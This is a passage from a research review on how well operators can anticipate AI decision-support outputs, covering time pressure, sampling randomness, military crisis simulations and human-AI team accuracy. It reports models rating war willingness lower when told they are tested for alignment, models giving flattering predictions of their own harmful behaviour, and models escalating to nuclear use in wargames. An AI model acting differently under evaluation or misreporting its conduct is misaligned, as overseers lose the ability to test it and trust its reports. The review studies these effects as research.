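Asking operators to decide before they see the AI's output is harder to justify when they are short of time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 159 online participants logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In half of the five-minute shifts, participants had 60 seconds per alien, plus 20 seconds to revise if they saw the advice after answering. A clock turned red when the time ran out, but they could keep working.

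In the table, over-reliance is how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or inferior.

| | Advice first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle, no clock | 48 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Time per puzzle, with clock | 39 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Over-reliance, no clock | 51% | 37% |
| Over-reliance, with clock | 56% | 42% |
| Accuracy score, no clock | 74% | 75% |
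| Accuracy score, with clock | 72% | 75% |

Participants who had worked with the clock kept hurrying after it disappeared, which made it harder to compare work with and without it. A second experiment with 316 people therefore gave each person either a clock throughout or none. Without a clock, seeing the advice before or after giving their own answer made no clear difference to people's time or over-reliance. With a clock, people who saw the advice first were faster but over-relied on it more than those who answered first, while accuracy was again similar.

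Time pressure may change how much people rely on advice without their noticing. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI-assisted pathology, average reliance on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, while average confidence went from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5. An operator whose confidence stays the same has no obvious reason to slow down. The difference in reliance is modest, though, and these are simple averages over 560 assessments.

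### What do people do while they wait?

Buçinca and colleagues included the 30-second wait because they expected people to form a hypothesis about the right answer while waiting, then check the AI's explanation against it. They were building on *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, in which Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found that a slower response can help people judge how accurate an algorithm is.

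*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) describes online and in-person experiments in which different groups made simple visual judgements with advice from faster or slower algorithms. People given slower algorithms followed good ones more and bad ones somewhat less. They were better at telling a good algorithm from a bad one, but this doesn't show that they could tell which outputs of a single system were wrong.

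Park's interviews bear more directly on anticipation. People said they used the wait to think about how they and the algorithm each reached an estimate, and to compare the two. Someone who thinks through how an algorithm works may well form an expectation of its answer. But the experiments measured how people used the advice, so they can't show whether any such expectation was correct.

Slow responses can also reduce trust in an algorithm. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) found that people trusted slow predictions less when they came from an algorithm, but not when they came from a person. People took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases. Efendić and colleagues explain that people thought prediction was hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so they associated effort with better predictions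 only in humans.

*Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes a common view that people treat the time an answer takes as information about the answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan and Nov (2026) had 240 people do office tasks with a language model whose response time varied. Participants tended to interpret a modest pause as a sign of deliberation and a long one as inefficiency. Both interpretations were mistaken, since the same model wrote every answer.

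A wait can help an operator foresee errors if its length is related to the chance of an error. Suppose System A produces a label in two seconds by day and in ten at night, when half of its labels are wrong. The officer could learn to check any label that is slow to appear. A fixed delay added by the designer gives her time to think, but it doesn't help her tell which labels are more likely to be wrong.

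### Can the system announce its next step?

Unlike a pause, an announcement gives the operator part of the answer. Announcements are most obviously useful with machines that act. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) note in *The Journey or the Destination* that people increasingly give robots a goal and leave the method open, which can lead to unexpected behaviour. Their experiment measured trust, not whether people could predict the robot. In airliners, announcing mode changes in advance would have spared some of Woods and Sarter's pilots a surprise.

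A decision-support system can show in advance when it will produce a recommendation, what data it will use and what would change the result, but it can't show the recommendation itself without in effect making it. For example, the analyst with the border question might see that the system will rerun its forecast at 18:00 with new satellite images. She could then hold her message to the minister until the evening, although she still wouldn't know whether the probability would rise or fall. She would learn more from "Above 70% if the images show troops at the crossing". How much such a display helps depends on what it contains as well as when it appears, and the Minecraft decision tree is the nearest thing to a test of this.

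An early announcement also has to remain true. If new data arrive at 17:50 and the system changes its plan without updating the announcement, the analyst will be more surprised than if there had been no announcement.

### Twenty seconds or two days

The NATO paper *Transparency over Time* argues that explanation during a task competes with the task for the operator's attention. Most explanation must therefore happen before the task, during planning, or after it, during review.

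*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) gives similar advice for urgent teamwork. It recommends rehearsed routines (including "plays" like those in sport), briefings, debriefings and limits on how much information people receive under pressure. The researchers drew these guidelines from a literature review and two workshops with experts from fields such as defence and healthcare, but did not test them.

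The argument is strongest for very short decisions. Suppose the officer has 20 seconds to decide whether to send her patrol boat after a vessel that is about to leave her area. People took 56 seconds on the alien puzzles when they answered first and then saw advice, so a similar routine would take too long. But she could follow a rule that she and her team agreed on before the watch, such as accepting System A's labels by day and checking them at night. After the watch, they can review the labels that surprised her and find out why the system gave them.

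Information on the screen can still help, even in 20 seconds. The more transparent screen in the Australian vehicle task helped students who had at most 25 seconds, although they had nothing else to do. The team can also plan only for failures it has thought of. For other failures, the officer needs at least a short warning on the screen, such as "vessel type not in training data", and a safe action to fall back on.

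The analyst has two days, so she loses little by reading an explanation. She can write down her own estimate on the first morning, run the system that afternoon, and spend the next day changing the inputs to see which ones affect the forecast. The extra time may also protect her from anchoring. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and others in which people with more time relied more on their own knowledge and less on the AI's recommendation. The NATO paper's argument is weak here, unless she is handling many other questions at the same time.

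Explaining an AI system before a task can help people anticipate its output. Stringham and colleagues' lessons on GPT-3.5 did, although Narayanan and Feigh's briefing made people no better at choosing when to agree with their AI agents. The evidence for explaining afterwards is weaker. In Anderson and colleagues' strategy game, most people got an explanation after each prediction, and no group clearly improved. A proper debriefing might work better because people could discuss the case and look for a pattern across several outputs that surprised them.

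### Recording what the system is expected to output

Asking operators for their own answer before showing them the AI's is a standard research method. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes its three stages as an initial human prediction, the AI's advice and a final decision, which together let researchers calculate reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used the same order to study how people identify friendly and enemy aircraft. In both, the first answer is about the person or aircraft, not about what the AI will output.

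Operators could instead record what they expect the system to output, which can differ from their own judgement. With System B, for example, the officer might recognise a fishing boat heading home at ten knots but expect the system to label it a cargo ship because it is travelling faster than eight knots. If that label appears, she will disagree with it but not be surprised, and she can overrule it with confidence.

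Now suppose a cargo ship slows to six knots for the harbour pilot. The operator recognises it as a cargo ship but expects the system to label it "fishing boat" because of its low speed. The system outputs "cargo ship". If she had recorded only her own judgement, it would match the output and nobody would look further. A record of her forecast would show that the system had departed from its rule, perhaps because the speed reading was wrong or the supplier had changed the software overnight.

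If the operator records a probability with her forecast, it also shows how surprising the output was. A label she gave a 5% chance carries 4.3 bits of information when it appears, while one she gave 45% carries only 1.2. Her unit could require someone to check any case above a set number of bits.

A run of forecasts can show that her mental model is out of date, but it is a sensitive test only for a system she can already predict well. She normally foresees 95% of System B's labels, so if surprises are independent of one another, she would get three or more surprises in ten vessels only about 1% of the time. Three in a morning would be a good reason to call the supplier. She foresees only 65% of System A's labels, so she would get three or more surprises in ten about three-quarters of the time, even when her mental model is current.

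An operator's own judgement is a poor forecast of a system's output, although many people may use it as one. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), a review of earlier studies, reports that users often expect a system's output to resemble their own conclusions. The radiologists who read the X-rays before seeing the AI's output matched it on 89% of findings, after changing almost none of their initial answers. Someone who guessed "no flag" every time would have matched it just as often, because the AI flagged 11% of findings.

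No experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to record either their own decision or a forecast of the system's output. The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues come closest. In the first, participants forecast the model's estimate before giving their own. In the third, participants gave their own estimates before they knew about the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better.

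This may be a reason not to record a forecast first. Working out what a model will do could draw attention to its arithmetic and away from the unusual apartment. But the comparison is across separate experiments, and participants in the first could also see the model's details from the start. Either difference could explain the result. An operator could avoid the problem by recording her own judgement and then her forecast, both before she sees the output.

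Recording forecasts could also make an officer less careful with outputs she expects. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a study of how people use explanations, participants were less motivated to check the explanation when a prediction matched their expectations. One said they might "not even waste my time". If the officer checks only surprising outputs, she may let through a wrong label that she correctly predicted, which is another reason to record her own judgement alongside her forecast.

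The analyst with two days has time to write down the output she expects, such as "between 50% and 70%", before she runs the system. The officer has only 20 seconds, which is too short to fill in a form, but she could practise on recordings of past vessels during a quiet watch, writing down the label she expects before looking at the system's.

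## Why can the same question get a different answer?

The analyst with the border question expects her system to output a probability between 50% and 70%. She runs it and gets 62%. An hour later, a colleague asks the same question and gets 45%. Her forecast was right for the first run and wrong for the second, although she knew the system equally well both times.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the causes of different answers to the same question by where they arise: the random choice of words, the calculations on the server, the material supplied with the question, and the live data the system looks up. The wording of the question and changes to the model also matter. Some of this variation follows a pattern that an operator could learn, but some is random, and experience would not help her foresee it.

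### A weighted draw for every word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token *i*, the sum covers the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the next step as a weighted random choice. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

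Suppose a model has to label a vessel "hostile" or "neutral", and "hostile" scores 1.39 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the model outputs "hostile" 80% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 94% of the time, and at 2, 67%. At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the token with the highest score.

In a longer answer, each draw also affects the ones after it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all are nonsense that a model would almost never produce, but one different word near the beginning can lead to a different argument and conclusion. If the system also searches databases, a different word can change what it searches for and therefore the evidence it finds.

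### The limit on foresight

If the model answers "hostile" in 80% of runs and "neutral" in the other 20%, two independent runs agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. An operator who must predict the answer does best by always predicting "hostile", which is right in 80% of runs. Better explanations or more training can't raise that figure, because she has no way to know beforehand which runs will produce "neutral".

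More generally, if the model gives answer *k* with probability pₖ, then

chance that two runs agree = Σ pₖ²

highest possible simulation accuracy = the largest pₖ

An operator who uses a single earlier run as her forecast will be right only 68% of the time, because that run may have been unusual. Using the majority answer from five earlier runs raises this to about 77%.

A fair test of anticipation should allow for this limit. The earlier formula for improvement over a naive guess, (*S* − *B*)/(1 − *B*), assumes a perfect score is possible. If the highest possible score is *C*, the fairer measure is (*S* − *B*)/(*C* − *B*). For example, an operator who scores 74% when a naive guess would score 50% has made 48% of the improvement needed for a perfect score. If the highest possible score is 80%, she has made 80% of the possible improvement.

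If a system labels the same input "hostile" 80% of the time, an operator can know those odds and still not know which label will come next. Her best forecast is an 80% probability of "hostile", and about one label in five will be something else. Even with that forecast, her average surprise cannot fall below 0.72 bits per label.

She can also forecast the majority label from five runs instead of the label from a single run. The majority label will be "hostile" 94% of the time, which makes it much easier to anticipate. But if the vessel is neutral, the majority label will be wrong 94% of the time, so greater consistency can make an error more likely. The display should also show how the five runs split, because a three-to-two split is a warning she would miss if she saw only the majority label.

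Five runs may be too few for some tasks. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) cites work in which about five repeats made the results of ordinary question-and-answer tests much more stable. It argues that strategic games need more repeats, because each player's moves also depend on the opponent's.

### Why doesn't a temperature of zero settle it?

At a temperature of 0, the model makes no random draw, but commercial systems still give varying answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

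A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The analyst's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The server would give the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests. Thinking Machines found that text generation is not affected by the unpredictable order in which processors finish their work, which many engineers had blamed for the differing answers.

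Rounding errors are tiny, so at a temperature of 0 they can change a token only when two scores are almost equal. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that at higher temperatures they significantly affected tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly affected those with probabilities near 0 or 1. According to *The Unseen Variable*, a blog post about the Thinking Machines work, 1,000 runs of one prompt at a temperature of 0 produced 80 different texts. After the company changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. Some of the 80 texts may have differed only in phrasing, so the model may have reached fewer than 80 different conclusions.

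The change makes a system slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its own version, compared with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines reported. The LMSYS software can also fix the random draws in advance, so a system repeats its answer even at a higher temperature.

Repeatable output helps an investigator reconstruct what an operator saw, but it does much less to help the operator anticipate the output. Even if the system now gives "neutral" every time for a certain vessel, an operator who has never run that vessel through the system still knows only the 80–20 odds.

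### Does the wording matter?

Two analysts will rarely type exactly the same question. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, tested how much this changes the answer. They asked five models, all now obsolete, to advise a US president in a fictional naval crisis with China. They scored how much two pieces of advice differed, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37.

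At a temperature of 1, all five models gave advice that varied far more than synonyms or reordering could explain. The researchers then set the temperature to 0 for the four OpenAI models and wrote 20 versions of the prompt that all meant the same thing. The advice varied less than at a temperature of 1, but for three of the four models it varied about as much as it had for a single prompt at a temperature of 0.2. Rewording clearly changed the advice, though less than sampling at the usual temperature did.

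The score compares texts, and different texts may lead to similar decisions. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. One answer recommended talks through the United Nations, a stronger naval task force and the withdrawal of a damaged destroyer. The other recommended a closed session of the UN Security Council, a hotline, $200 million for automated defences and permission to use flares against militia boats. An operator who forecast "diplomacy at the UN and better defences for the ships" would have been right both times, but an officer preparing the orders would have needed a more exact forecast.

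Some changes in wording have consistent effects, though nobody is likely to learn how each synonym affects a model. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios combined high or low values of five factors, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims. Each model rated each scenario ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added and ten times without it. Adding the sentence reduced the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the rating fell for every model.

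An operator could learn to expect a fall, but she couldn't correct for it by adding 13 points, because the fall ranged from five points for one model to 27 for another. The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The probability of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models with it. If a unit tries out a system using prompts that mention a test, its operators may form the wrong expectations for ordinary use. However, the scenarios contained very little detail, and Chupilkin tried only one sentence, which was unusually direct.

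### Did the evidence change?

Many decision-support systems look up documents and add them to the question before the model answers. If two analysts type the same question an hour apart, the second may get a different answer because the system has added a new border report.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) gave models only the information available at successive moments in the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict. The models' accounts shifted from expecting rapid containment to describing wider escalation and exhaustion. Such changes are often desirable because a forecast should reflect recent news. An operator can partly anticipate these changes if the screen lists the documents that have changed since the last run.

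Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving the material a system retrieved so that someone can rerun the system with it. The analyst could then run the question several times with each set of documents, old and new. If the old set gives results around 62% and the new set around 45%, the documents probably explain the change. If both sets give results ranging from 45% to 62%, the difference between her result and her colleague's may have been due to chance.

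### What does an update do to a mental model?

A supplier can also replace the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns users that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a "fingerprint" to help them track changes to the system. An operator who never sees the fingerprint may still expect the system to behave as it did before a change.

Suppose a ship classifier labels 80 of 100 vessels correctly, and a new version labels 90 of the same 100 correctly but gets eight wrong that the old version got right.

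| | Old version right | Old version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New version right | 72 | 18 |
| New version wrong | 8 | 2 |

In 2019, the computer scientist Gagan Bansal and his colleagues proposed a compatibility score for such updates. It is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

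Here the score is 72/80, or 90%. Even a score this high is what one would expect if the new version's errors were unrelated to the old version's. The new version is wrong on two of the 20 vessels the old version got wrong and on eight of the 80 it got right, which is 10% of each group. What the watch officer had learned about where to expect errors therefore no longer helps to predict them.

If she knew exactly which 20 vessels the old version mislabeled and checked them by radio, she finished with 100 correct labels. With the same routine, she now finishes with 92, even though the system's accuracy has risen by ten percentage points. A different update might have corrected ten of the old errors and introduced no new ones. Its accuracy would also be 90%, but its compatibility would be 100%, and her routine would still give her 100 correct labels.

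When a model's answers vary randomly, its compatibility score can fall below 100% even if the model hasn't changed. For example, a model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would score only about 80% when compared with itself. A supplier should therefore run the old version twice, score one run against the other, and use the result as the baseline for judging the update. The score also doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another, which could still surprise an operator who had learned to expect the first.

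### Language models in simulated crises

Simulations of military crises show several of these kinds of variation at once. They show how consistent a model's recommendations are, but they seldom test whether a person can foresee them.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) reported that all five models tested escalated conflicts in patterns that were hard to predict. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts, who played through a simulated US–China crisis in 48 teams. The researchers counted how often the teams chose each of 21 actions, and had the models simulate similar teams. How often an action was chosen did not differ significantly between the experts and GPT-3.5 for 16 actions, GPT-4 for ten and GPT-4o for nine.

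An operator who tried to predict GPT-4o by asking what an expert would do would therefore have misjudged how often it chose 12 of the 21 actions. Descriptions of the players would not have helped either, since even labels such as "pacifist" or "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to what the models chose. Those models and their particular preferences are now out of date.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on repeated answers. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 9,514 multiple-choice questions five times each. In questions about crises, a model had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of these questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini.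 On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

These figures give a rough limit on how well a person could predict the answers. At least four of the five answers agreed for 67% of the questions, and at least three agreed for about 85%. Someone who always predicted the most common of the five answers to each question would have matched about 80% of the runs. Sampling did not cause all of the variation, because the researchers also shuffled the options, but their order had little overall effect on what the models chose.

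Forecasting the general level of force would have been easier. For 53% of the questions, all five answers stayed within one of three levels: no escalation, conventional force or nuclear force. Only 11% of the questions produced both "no escalation" and a nuclear option. Agreement also depended on the subject. All five answers agreed for 99% of the questions about whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, because the models almost always advised against it.

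Some of the differences were regular enough to learn. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect real differences in strategy. An analyst who knew the pattern could expect more nuclear threats in advice for North Korea, but couldn't predict which run would contain one.

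Changes in the situation can matter more than chance. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 17% of its open-ended games, but did so in every game with a deadline. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

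Each model also had to forecast its rival's next move, so the games tested anticipation, though by models instead of people. In open-ended games the forecasts were often good. Claude's missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000. In games with a deadline, experience of the rival could make forecasts worse. In the last turn of one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's pattern of backing down and forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's rule for random accidents then turned into all-out nuclear war. An operator who had learned how a system usually behaves on quiet days could make the same kind of mistake in a crisis. Rehearsing with deadlines would give her a chance to discover beforehand how its behavior changes.

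A game's objective may have a similar effect. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes AI players that avoided war in a border dispute, even after one side received new nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead gave that side the explicit aim of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear use. They ran each version only a few times, so chance could explain some of the difference. Unlike in Payne's games, the players could also set their own goals and describe any move they liked, and League and Dawson don't know which of these differences mattered.

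Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame involving language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. He proposes using open-ended games to stress-test models that influence decisions. Such games could help testers find deadlines or objectives that change a system's advice, if they repeat each game often enough to distinguish a pattern from chance.

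### Can a second system make the forecast?

If a model's behaviour has patterns that people can't see, another model might learn them. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained models they call Behavior Forecasters. Each one starts as a copy of the model it predicts. It reads one completed run, including the question, the written reasoning and the answer, then estimates how likely the original model is to repeat that answer, or how much the answer depends on each part of the question.

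To train the forecasters, the researchers ran the original model ten times on each question, and ten more times with each part of the question removed. They then compared the forecasters with two much larger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs without special training. A rank correlation of 1 means that a forecaster ranked all the answers correctly from least to most repeatable. For the small model Qwen3.5-2B, the trained forecaster scored 0.74, Claude 0.27 and GPT-5.4 0.22. On how much each part of the question mattered, the trained forecaster scored 0.65, Claude 0.52 and GPT-5.4 0.42.

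This is good evidence that one run contains clues that an untrained reader misses. But the forecasters did poorly on a kind of problem they had not seen in training, with correlations for repeatability ranging from almost zero to 0.24. Some further training on the new problems raised the correlations to between 0.19 and 0.54. The experiments covered two small models and problems in mathematics, logic and fact-checking, and no operator used the forecasts.

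A Behavior Forecaster also needs a completed run, so it can't help anyone anticipate the first output. The analyst could have used one to learn that her 62% was unlikely to come up again, but with two days to spare, she could also find that out by running the question ten times. The watch officer has no time for ten runs and would gain more from a quick estimate.

The research programme in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* is more ambitious because it includes forecasts made before an AI system runs. In one of its examples, a team uses language models to put data into a standard format. A second system, the predictor, forecasts which items a model will handle correctly, and the team rejects the rest. The paper proposes choosing the model and the predictor as a pair, so that a buyer can weigh the model's performance against how well the predictor forecasts it.

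Randomness limits how accurate any such forecaster can be. The supplier would also have to retrain it with every update, because a forecaster that had learned the old ship classifier's errors perfectly would fail to predict eight of the new version's ten errors, as the officer did.

### Can the model predict itself?

Asking the model what it will do would be simpler. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, using models from six companies and nine sets of tasks. In one set, each model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed, across various subjects. The researchers then correlated these predictions with the model's measured behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track them at all.

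| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
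| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' answers about themselves described how AI systems tend to behave and contained almost nothing specific to the model that gave them. The answers were also flattering, since the models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The largest models' predictions were not significantly better than those of the smaller ones. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before the training.

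These results give an operator little reason to rely on a model's description of how it usually behaves. The model may be more informative about a particular task, as in the programming study described earlier.

Other models' measured behaviour was, on average, the best guide to how a model would behave, but it fails where models differ. On one test of whether models follow a company's rules during a long task, other models' behaviour had a correlation of −0.09 with that of the model being predicted. The analyst can't assume that her system forecasts border closures as other systems do. She would learn more by running it several times on past crises, giving it only the reports available at the time, and recording how much its answers vary.

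## Can anyone foresee what operator and system will decide together?

In the border example, the minister acts on the analyst's warning, not on the system's forecast, so foreseeing the warning requires predicting how the analyst will respond to the forecast as well as what the system will output.

For any case, let *s* be the system's output and *h* the operator's own choice. Then

joint decision = *s* if the operator accepts the output, or *h* if she rejects it

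To foresee the joint decision, a commander has to predict what the system will output, whether the operator will accept it, and what she will choose instead if she doesn't. A forward simulation test measures only how well someone predicts the output.

### One label, two operators

Suppose an air-defence system always labels a certain kind of radar track "hostile". The commander knows this, so he can always predict the label. The day-watch operator accepts these labels 95% of the time, and the night-watch operator accepts them 60% of the time. When either operator rejects a label, they report "not hostile".

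The commander's best guess for the joint decision is "hostile" on both watches. He will be wrong about one track in 20 by day and two in five at night. If both operators judged the same track independently, they would reach the same decision 59% of the time (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40). The system's label never changes, so all the uncertainty comes from the operators.

The night operator's decisions may be predictable even though she accepts the label 60% of the time. Perhaps she accepts it whenever the aircraft fails to answer the radio, which happens with 60% of these tracks. A commander who knows her rule and listens to the radio could then predict every decision. If she follows no rule that he can discover, he can't expect to predict more than 60% of her decisions correctly.

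An operator and system together can also be easier to predict than the system alone. Suppose there are only two possible labels, and an operator accepts the system's output only when it matches her own judgement. She will then always report her own judgement. Her decisions would be no harder to predict with an erratic system than without a system, but the system would contribute nothing to them.

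### Did she accept the output or just agree with it?

An operator's decision can match the system's output because the system persuaded her or because she had already reached the same conclusion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore treats reliance as unknowable when a person's first answer matches the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues likewise calculated acceptance only from cases where the first answer and the advice differed. For datasets without first answers, they estimated acceptance by comparing people who saw the advice with people who didn't. For example, if 40% of people working alone contradict the AI's label but only 10% do so after seeing it, the advice has changed the answers of three-quarters of the people who would otherwise have contradicted it.

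As long as the system stays the same, a commander needs to know only how often the final decision matches the output, not whether the operator relied on the output or simply agreed with it. The difference matters when an update reverses a label. An operator who relied on the old label will probably follow the new one, while an operator who simply agreed with the old label will probably reject the new one.

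### Does knowing about AI change how much people rely on it?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured acceptance of advice in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

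Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. By their estimates, people at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with more background, then fell to 16% for those at the top. It also varied with skill at the task, from more than 25% for people who had got every practice round wrong to 18% for those with a perfect score.

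This curve describes large groups and would hardly help a commander predict what one operator will do. At every level of the index, people kept their first answer at least 75% of the time, so the best guess for anyone is that they will keep it. One of the statistical models, which covered only the rounds with AI advice, explained just 1.5% of the variation in whether people changed their answers. It used the difficulty of the round, the description of the AI, and the person's practice score, age, sex, education and country. It did not include whether the advice contradicted the person's first answer, which would probably have explained much more.

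*What is Human in Judgment?* compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from the original experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18% for the public. These estimates adjust for differences in practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and attitudes towards it. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, so their military training may not explain the difference.

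The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the public. This is useful for forecasting because commanders usually know what their operators have heard about a system.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. It is supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. The study counts 516 such trials for the cadets, but they would have received only about 520 AI recommendations in all the easier rounds combined. The count therefore probably includes many trials in which a cadet kept a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed.

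### When does a team do better than its members?

A much larger body of research has measured how accurate joint decisions are. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (team's average score − average score of the person or AI alone) / standard deviation

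On average, human-AI teams did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone, person or AI (*g* = −0.23). The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options (−0.27), as most operators of decision-support systems do. Teams gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, but this could be due to chance.

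The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. The team beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

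In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people alone by a similar margin (0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI's score alone, the teams did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by a slightly larger margin than before (−0.35). Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the pattern matches their earlier one and comes from almost entirely different studies.

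These averages allow a rough forecast of a team's accuracy. If System A labels ships better than the watch officer does, the team will probably score somewhere between the two. But results varied greatly among experiments, and even an exact accuracy figure is little help in predicting individual decisions. In the hotel task, overruling a correct label made the team wrong, and overruling an incorrect one made it right. A fall from 73% to 69% could mean that people overruled four correct labels in every hundred reviews and no incorrect ones, so the joint decision differed from the AI's label 4% of the time. It could also mean that they overruled 31 correct labels and all 27 incorrect ones, so it differed 58% of the time.

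### Can a commander tell which operators will benefit?

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found that neither years of experience, specialising in chest X-rays nor previous use of AI tools predicted which radiologists would benefit from AI. The 140 radiologists in the study estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays with and without AI. Its effect on each radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4 points on a 100-point scale.

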